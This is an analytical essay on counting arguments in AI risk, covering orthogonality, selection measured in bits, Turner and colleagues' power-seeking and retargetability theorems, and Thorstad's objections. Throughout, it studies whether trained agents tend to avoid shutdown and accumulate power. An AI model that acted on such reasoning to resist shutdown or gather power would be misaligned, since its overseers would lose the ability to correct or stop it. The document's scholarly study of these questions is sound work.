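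*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses people who discuss orthogonality of equivocating between the claim that intelligence and motivation can vary independently and the claim that alignment is extremely unlikely. The accusation fits anyone who cites Bostrom's thesis as evidence for the second claim. It doesn't refute the second claim, which might have other support.

### Random proteins and trained networks

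Gyges compares the stronger claim to a creationist argument against evolution. Creationists count the possible sequences of a protein, estimate that only one in 10^77 or one in 10^150 would work, and conclude that a working one could never have arisen naturally. These figures describe a protein assembled in a single random draw, whereas natural selection keeps useful mutations and builds on them. Working proteins also tend to resemble other working proteins. The proteins that let people see red and green are about 96% similar, so evolution could get from one to the other fairly easily, although either would be extremely improbable from scratch.

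Gyges argues that training is also a search through a structured space. Picking a mind at random would be like setting a neural network's parameters at random and then not training it, which gives nothing useful. Developers instead start from data that mostly come from humans and from earlier systems whose behaviour they can study. Gyges thinks it would be harder to make something intelligent without giving it a lot of information about people. On this view, the count of all possible minds has little if any relevance to the next AI system.

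He disputes the claim that disaster is nearly certain. He grants that AI could be dangerous or strange, that training with no human values in the data or the objective would produce few human-friendly traits, and that human data can teach values that are bad for people.

The protein comparison shows that a tiny share of a space can be easy to reach, but it is less helpful for predicting which tiny share training will reach. Natural selection finds proteins that work because it favours them. Training favours behaviour that scores well, and a bad goal may produce such behaviour as reliably as a good one. The book's website draws the opposite lesson from biology: evolution selected people for spreading their genes, yet most people have no inner drive to have as many children as possible, and few rushed to sperm and egg banks when those became available.

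The website also reports an online poll that asked more than 1,500 people whether they would pay $1 for a million children around the world to each be born with one of their chromosomes, which is genetically equivalent to having about 21,739 children. About 49% declined. The website warns against taking this too seriously, since the offer came from "a shady superbeing" and the respondents were not a representative sample. Still, evolution shows that a search can succeed at what it selects for and produce goals only loosely related to it.

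Gyges could reply that developers, unlike evolution, can look inside a system and correct it between small steps. He says things would go very wrong only if researchers badly misjudged how large a step they had taken or how well they understood what they already had. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this kind of misjudgement, because they think a system's drives will settle into a new balance once it becomes much smarter and can change its surroundings. The two sides disagree about how AI develops, and counting minds doesn't help resolve that.

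### Is a friendly goal rare under every reasonable measure?

A more careful defender of the stronger claim can accept that training is not a random draw, but still argue that we have to start from some measure, and that every reasonable measure gives human-friendly goals a tiny share unless we put in information about humans.

A 2026 forum exchange tested this reply. *Counting arguments in AI safety* used Bertrand's chords to argue that "random" means nothing until we know how the sampling works. A commenter answered that this only moves the problem up a level, because we could spread our uncertainty over many spaces and almost none of them give much room to minds that value human happiness. The post's author called this "a counting argument about counting arguments" and said it was open to the same objection. That is correct as far as it goes, since "almost none" of the measures needs a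 measure over measures, which is the regress that Shackel found in meta-indifference.

The defender can avoid the regress by naming a family of measures and proving something about all of them. Imagine a million species that might have built an AI, of which humans are one. Call a goal good for a species if its achievement would be good for that species had it been the builder. Then take any measure that treats the species alike, so that a goal has the same probability of being good for each. The million probabilities add up to the average number of species that a goal is good for, so

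P(good for humans) = average number of species a goal is good for ÷ 1,000,000.

If the average is 1, the probability is one in a million. This holds for every measure in the family, so we don't have to weigh the measures against each other.

However, the average could be much higher, because a goal of helping all creatures with feelings might be good for nearly all the species. If such goals had 1% of the probability and were good for all million species, the average would be at least 10,000 species, and the probability that a goal is good for humans would be at least 1%. The result also stops applying once humans get special treatment, as they do when a system learns from human text. So the defender is right that something has to favour humans or a very broad kind of benevolence. It is still unclear whether training does this enough.

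The commenter largely agreed that this is the part that needs arguing, and illustrated it with made-up numbers. A random neural network that happened to be superintelligent might have a one in 10^9999 chance of being friendly, one that started from a model trained on human text about 20%, and one with further training perhaps 50%. Going from the first figure to 20% takes about 33,200 doublings, and going from 20% to 50% takes a little more than one. Somebody with these views could start from one in 10^5000 instead and reach almost the same conclusions, provided that what they know about training still led them to 20%.

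The author drew a comparison with animals. Of the possible DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny fraction would give it legs. Most would produce something like a blob of brain. Yet real selection processes have produced legs repeatedly. The author concluded that we don't know how hard it is to set up a selection process that reliably produces AIs that don't kill us.

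This is a good reply to anyone who infers improbability from the count alone. But legs evolve readily because they help an animal move on land, and an animal without them would need another way to do so. Friendly *behaviour* is similarly useful in training, but a friendly *goal* resembles legs only if other goals can't produce that behaviour as easily.

The author was inclined to refuse to give any probability, at least before learning about the process. The commenter objected with an imaginary bet in which someone wins a billion dollars if superintelligence doesn't kill everyone and pays one cent if it does. Almost anyone would accept. But if a person cares only about the expected money, accepting implies only that they put the chance of survival above about one in 100 billion. Someone whose range of probabilities ran from 1% to 99% would accept too, so the bet doesn't show that everyone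 has a precise number in mind. The author did accept that counting arguments provide some evidence, but thought they should be given less weight the further they are from how training works.

### Bits of selection

We can make the disagreement more precise by measuring selection in bits. One bit of selection halves the probability still in play, as a well-chosen yes-or-no question would. To move all the probability onto a set of measure m, we need

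−log₂(m) bits.

Picking out a set with measure 1/8 takes 3 bits of selection. Picking out the goals within 60 degrees of the intended one in 100 dimensions, about one in 20 million, takes about 24 bits. The creationists' one in 10^77 takes about 256 bits, and their one in 10^150 takes about 498. Probabilities that seem to rule something out therefore correspond to a fairly modest number of bits for a process that can accumulate selection.

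Suppose good goals have measure m = 2^−1000, or about one in 10^301. They would have roughly this measure if a good goal required 50 separate choices to come out right, each from a million equally likely options, because each choice takes about 20 bits. Now suppose each step of training rules out goals that hold half of the remaining probability, but never rules out a good goal. After k steps, good goals hold a 2^(k−1000) share of the remaining probability.

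| Halvings | Chance of a good goal |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10^301 |
| 500 | 1 in 3 × 10^150 |
| 990 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 999 | 1 in 2 |
| 1,000 | 1 |

The result stays close to zero until training has supplied all but the last few bits. Two people who agree that m is 2^−1000 can therefore reach opposite conclusions if one thinks training supplies 950 relevant bits and the other thinks it supplies 1,000.

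On the book's website, *If AIs are trained on human data* illustrates falling short with a million monkeys at typewriters trying to produce Shakespeare. If we settle for the first act of *Hamlet* and correct the typing errors, their chances become astronomically better but remain hopeless, as in the row for 500 halvings. The website doesn't estimate how many bits it takes to specify a good goal or how many bits human data provides, so the analogy illustrates the conclusion without supporting it.

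Training data contain plenty of bits in total. A thousand bits is only 125 characters of ordinary computer text, and large language models learn from trillions of words. A commenter on *The probability of an event under a simplicity prior* suggests a learned value function could be about as complex as the information in its training data. If so, the complexity of human values is not in itself an obstacle.

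Only the bits that distinguish good goals from bad ones make a good goal more probable. If systems with good goals always pass a test and those with bad goals pass half the time, keeping only the systems that pass provides one bit in favour of good goals. It would take about 1,000 such independent tests to raise the chance of a good goal from 2^−1000 to one half. If systems with bad goals pass 99% of the time, each test provides only 0.0145 bits, and about 69,000 tests are needed. If systems with bad goals always pass, no number of tests is enough. The barn painter is an example of this problem, because all of its possible motives led to a red barn.

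The calculation also takes m as given, and m depends on the measure and on what counts as a good goal. Yudkowsky and Soares think the target is narrow because a single missing value could ruin the outcome. For example, a superintelligence that shared every human value except the desire for novelty might repeat the same "best" day forever. Yet their website concedes that, instead of loading each value separately, developers could in principle give an AI the goal of doing what people mean, or would mean if they were wiser. If people had a thousand values that took ten bits each, listing them would take 10,000 bits, but a goal that referred to them indirectly might take far fewer. The website still describes this as very hard with current techniques, partly because the AI would need the right notion of "humanity" and of what people are trying to do.

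We also can't tell from the number of bits whether a search can find the target. Imagine a password of 1,000 random binary digits. If the computer reports only whether a whole guess is right, finding the password takes around 2^999 guesses on average. If it reports whether each digit is right as we type it, we need at most 1,000 attempts. Both searches need 1,000 bits of selection, but only the second gets useful feedback along the way. Gyges's point about structure is that training resembles the second search. His case is strong for capabilities, since training does find networks that work. For goals, the feedback has to depend on the system's goals as well as its behavior, and only evidence about trained systems can show how much it depends on those goals.

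## Power-seeking theorems and the distribution of rewards

According to the argument from instrumental convergence, most goals, good and bad alike, give a capable agent a reason to stay switched on and keep its options open. The argument therefore doesn't depend on good goals being rare. Turner and colleagues proved theorems of this kind in 2021 for agents that maximise reward in a finite Markov decision process. The choice of measure still matters even though the theorems cover every distribution over reward functions, because "most" in these theorems refers to a count that gives every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight.

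### Options as lists of visits

The paper's main example has eight states. From the start, the agent can shut down, which is terminal, or enter a room on the left or right. It can never return to the start. Each room has an entrance that leads to two more states, L1 and L2 on the left and R1 and R2 on the right. The agent can stay in R1 or R2, or move between them. It can also stay in L1, but from L2 it must go to L1 on the next step.

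Turner and colleagues describe each thing the agent could do by its visit distribution, which records how often the agent visits each state, with later visits discounted. In symbols, the visit distribution of a policy that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on is

f(γ) = e(s₀) + γe(s₁) + γ²e(s₂) + …,

where e(s) is a list with a 1 for state s and a 0 for every other state. With γ = 0.9, an agent that starts in R1 and stays there makes 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 discounted visits to R1. If it moves to R2 at once and stays there, it makes 1 visit to R1 and 9 to R2. If it keeps alternating, it makes about 5.26 visits to R1 and 4.74 to R2. To find the value of a policy, we multiply each state's visits by its reward and add up the results.

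An agent in R1 therefore has three options, an agent in L1 has two (stay or alternate), and an agent that has shut down has one. Alternating between R1 and R2 is never strictly best, because the agent could do at least as well by staying in whichever has the higher reward, but alternating between L1 and L2 can be, because the agent cannot stay in L2.

### How the theorems define power

Turner and colleagues understand power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure it by asking how well the agent could do from a given state, on average, if its reward function came from a distribution D:

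POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V*(s, γ) is the value of the best policy from state s under reward function R, and E is the average over D. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets the reward for its current state whatever it does next. The factor in front turns a discounted total into an average reward per step.

Suppose the rewards are independent draws from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The highest of n such draws is n/(n + 1) on average. After shutdown, the agent can collect only one state's reward, so POWER is 1/2. From R1, it can collect the higher of two rewards forever, so POWER is 2/3. POWER at L1 is between these values, about 0.59 when γ = 0.9, because the agent can collect L2's reward only on every other step.

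These numbers depend on the distribution. If all the probability is on a reward function that gives 1 to shutdown and 0 to everything else, shutdown has a POWER of 1 and R1 has a POWER of 0. Saying that an agent "seeks power" in this sense therefore requires first choosing a measure over goals.

An action that leads to more POWER is not always optimal under most reward functions. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues describe an agent that can go north, to a state with a POWER of 3/4, or northeast, to a state with a POWER of 2/3. Going north gives access to every useful long-run outcome available from the northeast and at least one more. Yet under independent uniform rewards, going northeast is optimal with probability 2/3 and going north with probability 1/3, because the northern route is a detour for most reward functions. POWER is an average over reward functions, so large gains under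 a minority of them can make it high.

### Copies, orbits and the proof

To get a result that covers every distribution, Turner and colleagues compare the structure of the agent's options. If we relabel L1 as R1 and L2 as R2, the two options at L1 become "stay in R1" and "alternate between R1 and R2", both of which the agent has at R1. The options at R1 therefore contain a copy of the options at L1, plus the extra option of settling in R2. If we also swap the two entrances, every path through the left-hand room matches a path through the right-hand room, but some paths through the right-hand room have no match on the left.

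We can rearrange rewards among the states in the same way. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions we can reach by doing this. A reward function that gives 1 to a single state and 0 to the others has an orbit with eight members, one for each state. If all eight rewards are different, the orbit has 8! = 40,320 members. A distribution over reward functions also has an orbit, which contains every distribution we can get by applying the same rearrangement to all the functions it covers and keeping their probabilities unchanged.

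Now take two quantities that depend on the distribution, such as the probability that going right is optimal and the probability that going left is. Call them f₁ and f₂. Turner and colleagues write that f₁ is "greater for most" distributions than f₂ (or at least equal to it) if, in every orbit,

number of members with f₁ > f₂ ≥ number of members with f₁ < f₂.

They compare this to a vote among the members of the orbit. Their theorem implies that left can never beat right in this vote, at any discount rate. The proof has four steps. Let φ be the rearrangement that swaps the rewards of the left-hand and right-hand rooms, and suppose that a reward function R makes left strictly better than right.

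1. Every path on the left has a copy on the right, and under the swapped rewards φR the copy is worth what the original was worth under R. So the best path on the right is now worth at least as much as the best path on the left was.
2. Every path on the left is now worth what its copy on the right was worth under R. So the best path on the left is now worth no more than the best path on the right was.
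3. Putting these together, best left under φR ≤ best right under R < best left under R ≤ best right under φR. The swapped rewards therefore make right strictly better than left.
4. The swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one, so each orbit has at least as many members that favour right as favour left.

The swap does not change the reward for shutdown, so if left is the best of the agent's three choices under R, right is the best under φR. This step would fail if the agent had some other way into the two rooms, so the theorem's conditions rule that out.

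An orbit can still contain as many reward functions that favour left as favour right. In the orbit of a reward function that rewards a single state, three members favour left (those that reward the left-hand entrance, L1 or L2), three favour right, and two favour neither. Turner and colleagues prove that more members favour right than left in some orbits, but not in all.

### The result about shutdown

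Few real environments contain exact copies of this kind. Turner and colleagues therefore prove further results for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, the limiting case as γ approaches 1. Only the long-run share of time in each state matters to such an agent, so the rewards at the start and in the entrances do not affect its choices.

Their Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of long-run outcomes. If the first set contains a copy of the second, and neither shares any states with the agent's other useful outcomes, then for most reward distributions the first set is at least as likely to contain an optimal outcome. Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single state in which the agent could stay forever. If the agent could also reach another such state, then for most reward distributions ending up somewhere other than the first state is at least as likely to be optimal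 as staying there. If there are three or more such states, the reverse claim is false.

Shutdown is a state of this kind, and an agent can't leave it, so an agent that ends up elsewhere has to avoid it completely. This isn't true of a resting place the agent can leave. For example, the corollary implies that robots tend not to idle for ever in the centre of a particular room, but they might still pass through it.

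In the eight-state example with independent uniform rewards, each of the three choices has a 1/3 probability of being best for an agent that cares only about the next step. For an agent that maximises average reward, right is best with probability 47%, left with probability 29% and shutdown with probability 24%. Turner's informal account of the theorems, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* (2019), describes a position in noughts and crosses where the gap is larger. Five of the agent's six moves end the game at once, and the sixth leaves five final boards reachable. If the final boards have independent rewards and the agent cares enough about the future, the sixth move is best with probability 50% and each of the others with probability 10%.

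The copy condition matters even when the measure treats all states alike. Suppose an agent can either stay in one state for ever or alternate for ever between two others. Neither set of options contains a copy of the other. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, staying is best with probability 50%. This probability rises to 53% if high rewards are more common, with a density of 2x at reward x, and falls to 47% if low rewards are more common, with a density of 2(1 − x). Turner's informal account similarly uses a distribution skewed towards high rewards to show that a dead end can be optimal more often than a path that offers more choices.

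### Where the measure enters

If a measure is permutation-symmetric, as when rewards are drawn independently from one distribution, its orbit contains only that measure. The theorem's claim about most of the orbit then applies to that measure itself and becomes an ordinary inequality between probabilities. Anyone whose beliefs about the agent's rewards treat the eight states alike should think that going right is at least as likely to be optimal as going left.

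For any other distribution, the theorem doesn't imply this. Consider an observer who is 95% confident that the designers have rewarded shutdown and nothing else, and who spreads the remaining 5% over independent uniform rewards. Her distribution has an orbit of eight members, one for each state that could have received the 95%. For an agent that maximises average reward, avoiding shutdown is more likely to be optimal than shutting down in seven of the eight. Yet the observer should think that shutdown is optimal with probability

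0.95 + 0.05 × 0.235 ≈ 0.96.

The theorem is true of her distribution and gives her no reason to change her mind. The other seven members of its orbit are the beliefs she would have held if she had thought the designers were aiming at some other state. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that "most" refers to the counting measure on each orbit, which weights its members equally.

Counting the members of a reward function's orbit amounts to rearranging its rewards at random, with every permutation equally likely. We can generate any permutation-symmetric measure by choosing an orbit and then choosing one of its members with equal probability. A result that holds in every orbit therefore holds for every permutation-symmetric measure, whether it uses bell curves, lottery-like rewards or rewards that depend on each other, so we don't have to choose among these measures. But the theorem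 gives no probabilities for measures outside this family, including any that take account of what the designers wanted.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth, in a review published below Turner's informal account, objected that a Markov decision process treats the whole state of the world as a single object with no parts. This makes it hard to talk about resources, or about which parts of the world an agent cares about. Turner agreed. Treating states this way also causes a problem for the measure, because a permutation can give one of two nearly identical worlds the reward that belonged to a completely different one. An agent that wants a clean house would normally value two clean houses similarly, but most permutations of its rewards would destroy that pattern.

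### From optimal agents to retargetable ones

The 2021 theorems are about agents that find the best possible policy, which can lead to odd conclusions about power. Turner and colleagues remark that there is a policy under which the reader buys the winning lottery ticket, but we wouldn't normally say that the reader has the power to win the lottery. Grace pointed out that real systems also fall short of optimal behaviour.

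*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the argument doesn't require optimality. It considers any process that takes in a setting, such as a utility function or the reward function for a training run, and produces a probability for each outcome. Such a process is retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if some permutation of the settings turns every setting that makes A more likely than B into one that makes B more likely than A.

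The stronger version uses n permutations. These must map each setting that favours A to n different settings that favour B, and no two settings that favour A may map to the same one. The settings that favour B then outnumber those that favour A by at least n to 1 in every orbit.

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, in which the player's character can die by touching a ghost or survive to reach a cherry or an apple. If the three outcomes are assigned utilities of 10, 5 and 0, two of the six possible assignments make the ghost the best outcome and four make one of the fruits best. The ratio is 2 to 1 because two of the three outcomes involve survival.

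The process doesn't need to have goals. Another example is a process that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1, so five of the six settings lead to survival. A process that always chooses death isn't retargetable, because changing the setting doesn't change its choice.

For a trained system, we therefore count the settings that developers could feed into training. Turner and Tadepalli describe retargetability as a property of the training process and power-seeking as a property of the policy it produces. This brings the theory closer to real machine learning, but it also means we have to decide which settings to permute, and the result can depend heavily on that decision.

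"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" takes its main example from Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores rooms full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The question is whether a trained agent will leave the first room. Suppose the reward depends on which items the agent holds at the end, each item has its own positive value, and the training algorithm can explore the first room and three others. The agent stays in the first room only if a key is worth more than a sword, because it can get a key there but must leave to get a sword. If it would stay, swapping those two values makes it leave. So among all the ways of assigning a given set of values to the items (an orbit), at least as many lead the agent to leave as to stay.

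Now suppose that the reward can depend in any way on the screen the agent sees at step 1,000, and that we permute the rewards of whole screens. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, because outside the agent could be in many places with many combinations of points and items. For an agent that maximises this reward, settings that lead to leaving outnumber those that lead to staying by roughly the ratio of outside screens to inside ones. The game and the question are the same as before, but permuting screens gives a much stronger result than permuting the values of four items.

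The choice of which rewards to permute can even reverse the conclusion. Turner and Tadepalli imagine that the agent has five possible first actions and will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If the agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and we permute the rewards of actions, settings that favour one of the four deadly actions outnumber those that favour climbing down by at least 4 to 1. If we permute the rewards of later outcomes instead, most settings favour climbing down, because the agent can reach many more outcomes alive than dead.

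Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less concerning and less useful in practice. This seems reasonable because people generally want AI systems to achieve results, not just make particular movements. But the argument relies on how people use AI and doesn't follow from symmetry alone.

### Could the agent easily have had other values?

Thorstad doubts that permutations tell us much about behaviour. He first criticised the theorems in a 2024 working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, and his 2026 paper gives a numerical example using the eight-state environment. An agent values shutdown at 3, L1 and L2 at 2 each, R1 and R2 at 1 each, and the start and the two entrances at 0, so it prefers to shut down. If we swap the values of shutdown and R2, it prefers to enter the right-hand room, and if we swap those of shutdown and L1 instead, it prefers the left-hand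 room.

There are 1,680 distinct ways to arrange these eight values. For an agent that maximises its average reward, 1,210 arrangements make it strictly better to avoid shutdown, 321 make it strictly better to shut down, and 149 produce a tie. Arrangements that favour avoiding shutdown therefore outnumber those that favour shutdown by almost 4 to 1. The retargetability argument guarantees a ratio of at least 3 to 1, because there are three states other than shutdown in which the agent could stay for ever.

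Thorstad accepts that most permutations of an agent's values favour avoiding shutdown, but objects that they are "motivationally inert" because the agent acts on the values it has. The permutations would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them, which he doubts for a reasonably well-trained agent. He argues that a superintelligent agent would need far less than perfect moral learning to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. The number of terrible alternatives plays no part in how the agent reaches that conclusion.

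The best reply comes from Turner and Tadepalli's account of why training is useful. Developers want methods that can produce an agent for almost any task, so that changing the reward function changes what the agent does. Such a method is likely to be retargetable. The rearranged rewards then correspond to inputs that developers could actually type in, and the agent could easily have been different because its developers could easily have given it a different task. Turner and Tadepalli also expect better training methods to be more retargetable. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never learned to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge under any reward for items, so no choice of those rewards could retarget it towards the other rooms.

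This answers part of the objection. It makes the permutations real possibilities, but it doesn't make them equally likely. We can work out how much inequality the result can tolerate. Suppose the theorem pairs each setting that favours shutdown with n settings that favour avoiding it, and each of those is at least 1/k times as probable as the setting it came from. Then

P(avoiding shutdown is favoured) ≥ (n/k) · P(shutdown is favoured).

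In the eight-state environment, n is 3. Developers would have to make some shutdown-favouring settings more than three times as probable as their rearrangements before shutdown could become the more likely preference. With 1,000 other states in which the agent could stay, the factor would have to exceed 1,000. Slightly favouring safe goals would therefore not be enough in a large environment.

Thorstad would presumably say that decent training makes the factor k very large. In his example of the old lady, adding more possible crimes quickly increases the number of bad permutations, but a normal upbringing could still make her actual values millions of times more probable than any one of them. If k can be that large, a high n is weak support for predicting power-seeking. The disagreement is then about how strongly training favours some goals over their permutations, and neither the 2021 theorems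 nor the retargetability results contain an estimate of that.

Developers' preferences may also have the opposite effect, making real reward functions favour staying on even more often than random permutations do. Few people want a machine that gets its highest reward from being switched off, and most useful tasks require the machine to keep working. This would not necessarily be bad. Turner and Tadepalli point out that we might want a robotic cartographer to prevent its own deactivation, provided its goals are aligned with human interests.

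Thorstad separately objects to the step from avoiding shutdown to disempowering humanity. POWER measures how well an agent can achieve its goals, whatever they are, so an agent could seek it in order to help people or save the whales. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies for far-sighted agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but they write that they don't yet formally understand when or why seeking POWER would disempower others. Thorstad also questions the shutdown result itself with his "Dreamland" example, in which a large network of harmless states replaces the single shutdown state.

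### Turner's later view

In May 2023, Turner added a note to the top of his informal account. He still thought the account was beautiful and its narrow technical claims correct, but he now called it "practically irrelevant to alignment" because he thought it gave a very unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning.

The 2021 theorems assume that an agent pursues the reward function it was given. In practice, training uses rewards to adjust the parameters of a neural network, and the resulting network need not be trying to get reward. Turner and Tadepalli explain in a footnote that reward affects how a trained network generalises, but doesn't ensure that the network will keep optimising reward in situations unlike those in training. What people want differs in a similar way from what evolution selected them for. A measure over the reward functions that developers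 might use therefore does not by itself give a measure over the goals that trained agents might have.

Turner's change of mind doesn't affect the mathematics. We can still read R as what the agent wants, and the theorems then describe what an ideal maximiser of R would do. Tarsney proves more general results on this reading, with utility functions in place of rewards. But the permutation-symmetric measure becomes harder to justify, because we would need to know how rewards turn into goals as well as which rewards developers could specify.

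Turner thought the follow-up work with Tadepalli treated reward functions more realistically. It requires only that changing the reward changes the trained agent's behaviour in the right way. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that this will happen in advanced systems because different rewards will instil different internal goals, just as altering a person's reward circuitry would presumably change their priorities. If they are right, most settings of the reward function in each orbit would produce agents that tend to seek power. To say how often real training runs would produce such agents, we would still have to weight those settings by how often developers use them, or start from the goals compatible with training, as Krakovna and Kramár later did.

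## How splitting or merging states changes the count

The power-seeking theorems compare numbers of permutations, which depend on how many states there are, so applying them requires deciding what counts as one state. Dividing one state into several, or combining several into one, changes the count, just as a change of variable alters which ranges of a continuous quantity look equally large.

### Many ways to be switched off

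In the earlier example with nine ordinary states and shutdown, independent rewards gave shutdown a 1/10 chance of being best.

Now suppose we describe shutdown in more detail. The machine could be off with its arm raised or lowered, or with any of a large number of patterns left in its memory. If we list m of these states and draw a separate reward for each, there are m + 9 states, all equally likely to have the highest reward. So

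P(some shutdown state is best) = m/(m + 9).

With m shutdown states and nine ordinary states, the chance that a randomly drawn goal ranks a shutdown state highest is m/(m + 9), which is 10% for m = 1, 50% for m = 9 and 91% for m = 91. If we keep one shutdown state and split each of the nine ordinary states into ten, the chance falls to 1/91, or about 1.1%. If we merge the nine ordinary states into one, it rises to 1/2. The measure is permutation-symmetric in every case, so symmetry gives no reason to prefer one of these answers.

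Splitting makes shutdown more attractive because the best of many draws tends to be high. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, a single draw averages 0.5, but the best of 91 averages about 0.99. Splitting shutdown into 91 states is therefore equivalent to keeping the original ten states but giving shutdown a reward density of 91x⁹⁰ and the other nine a flat density. Anyone who proposed that measure directly would have to explain why shutdown should be treated differently.

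The effect disappears if the agent doesn't care how it is switched off. If we draw one reward and give it to all the shutdown states, there are only ten independent draws, and shutdown is best with probability 10% for any m.

### Thorstad's Dreamland

Thorstad uses this kind of splitting to object to the shutdown result, replacing the shutdown state in the eight-state environment with "Dreamland", a network in which each state is one step from every other. An agent that enters Dreamland can never leave, and the states inside represent harmless internal processes such as counting sheep.

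If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of the options in either room. The theorem implies that, for most reward distributions, entering Dreamland is at least as likely to be optimal as entering the left-hand room, and likewise for the right-hand room. For an agent that maximises average reward, with independent uniform rewards, the single shutdown state was best with probability 24%. If the agent can stay in any Dreamland state, Dreamland is best with probability 76% when it has ten states and 97% when it has 100.

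Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with a dilemma. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, then developers could remove the danger by teaching agents about Dreamland, so the threat wouldn't last. Alternatively, they could argue that a sophisticated agent would notice that the Dreamland states are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply, but he points out that it abandons the original style of argument. If replacing shutdown with a large network would barely change what the agent does, we can't conclude much from the fact that shutdown was only one state.

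The first option is less damaging than Thorstad suggests. Most random reward functions make Dreamland the best choice only if it is large compared with what the agent could reach elsewhere. This is easy to arrange when the alternative is two small rooms. It would be much harder if the agent's reward could depend on every detail of the outside world, which has far more possible arrangements than any computer inside it. A defender could therefore accept the result for the toy environment but doubt that anyone could build a large enough Dreamland.

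The second option is more natural, and Thorstad is right about its drawback. But it also affects both sides of the comparison, because an agent that values all sheep-counting states alike may value many of the states outside Dreamland alike too. Suppose the nine ordinary states in the earlier example form three groups, and the agent values all the states within a group alike. Shutdown is then one of four options instead of one of ten, so its chance of being best rises from 10% to 25%.

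### Giving similar states similar rewards

We can repair the count by giving similar states correlated rewards. If an agent likes one shutdown state, it will then probably like the others. The correlation can range from 0, where the rewards are independent, to 1, where the states share a single reward.

Suppose there are 91 shutdown states and 9 ordinary ones, and each state's reward is drawn from the same bell curve. The shutdown states' rewards correlate with one another but not with those of the ordinary states.

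| Correlation between shutdown states | Chance that one of them is best |
|---|---|
| 0 | 91% |
| 0.5 | about 61% |
| 0.9 | about 27% |
| 0.99 | about 14% |
| 1 | 10% |

Even at 0.99, having 91 shutdown states makes a noticeable difference, because the agent can pick whichever is slightly better than the rest. So we need to know how similar the states' rewards are, not just that the states are similar.

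Choosing the correlations means deciding which differences an agent is likely to care about. Two switched-off machines with different patterns in memory seem equivalent to us, but not to an agent that wants a particular number stored there. Most people wouldn't care whether a house contained 999 or 1,000 paperclips, but an agent that wanted exactly 1,000 would. If we assume that agents probably won't have goals like these, we are making the kind of claim about their goals that the permutation-symmetric measure was supposed to let us avoid.

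Thorstad draws a similar lesson from Gallow's work, where a related problem arises from the choice between coarse "small" worlds and fully detailed "grand" ones. He thinks nobody can show that agents will seek power in a problematic way without more substantive assumptions about their nature and motivations. Tarsney is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence, but he also holds that we can't always rank an agent's options by power without substantive information about its final goals.

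These assumptions may still be reasonable. For example, a system trained mostly on human writing probably won't care much about the exact pattern in a switched-off computer's memory. But we expect this because of what we know about the training data, and two people who expect different kinds of training could reasonably choose different correlations.

### What the rewards attach to

So far the agent has cared only about where it ends up. It could also care about what it sees along the way, or about its own actions. Instrumental convergence can become much stronger or disappear completely depending on which of these the agent's goals can include.

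In a simple example, an agent controls a lamp with three buttons and makes two presses, choosing any button each time. On the first press, button 1 breaks the lamp permanently, button 2 turns it red and button 3 turns it blue. On the second press, a working lamp turns green, red or blue depending on the button, while a broken lamp stays dark. Nothing changes after that.

If the agent picked its first button at random, it would break the lamp one time in three. We can compare this with the chance that breaking the lamp is best when the agent assigns independent utilities to different things.

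- If it cares only about the lamp's final colour, there are four possibilities: dark, green, red and blue. Breaking the lamp is best with probability 1/4.
- If it cares about the whole sequence of colours, there are seven possibilities. The lamp can be dark twice, or it can be red or blue and then any of three colours. Breaking it is best with probability 1/7.
- If it also cares about which buttons it presses, there are nine possibilities, because it can still press any of the three buttons after breaking the lamp. Three of the nine begin with button 1, so breaking the lamp is best with probability 1/3.

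The agent could also care only whether the lamp ends up lit or dark, regardless of colour. There are then two possible outcomes, and breaking the lamp is best with probability 1/2.

The differences grow if the agent presses a button ten times under the same rules.

| What utility depends on | Two presses | Ten presses |
|---|---|---|
| Lit or dark at the end | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Final colour | 1/4 | 1/4 |
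| Sequence of colours | 1/7 | 1/39,367 |
| Sequence of colours and presses | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Turner found the same pattern in a wider class of environments. Convergence tends to be moderate for goals about states and very strong for goals about histories of observations. In deterministic environments, it vanishes for goals about histories that include actions.

The tendency for some actions to be best more often than others vanishes because the agent never runs out of actions. Every history that begins with button 1 has a partner that begins with button 2, even if the presses no longer affect anything but the record of them. Swapping the utilities of these partners turns any utility function that favours button 1 over button 2 into one that favours button 2 over button 1. No first press can therefore be the best choice more often than another. The choices of many such agents, each with its own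 random utility function, would look random.

### The blog that no one reads

A model that assigns rewards only to states can behave like one that rewards actions if its states include a record of the agent's actions, so we can't ignore goals about actions as a special case.

Turner discusses an example of this in *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*. A reader, Ofer, had imagined a student who describes every action in a blog that no one reads. If the state includes the blog's contents, no two sequences of actions lead to the same state. The environment becomes a tree with the same number of branches at every point. If rewards are independent, every state then has the same POWER.

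In the discussion below the post, Ofer argued that we could do this to any environment by adding an "action logger" that affects nothing else. He thought it made no sense for such a small addition to destroy the case for instrumental convergence. Turner replied that the result depends on how we choose the distribution over rewards in the new model. If we carry over the old distribution, the rewards don't depend on the log and the agent behaves as before. The tendency to avoid shutdown disappears if we instead draw a new reward for each state, counting states with different logs as different states.

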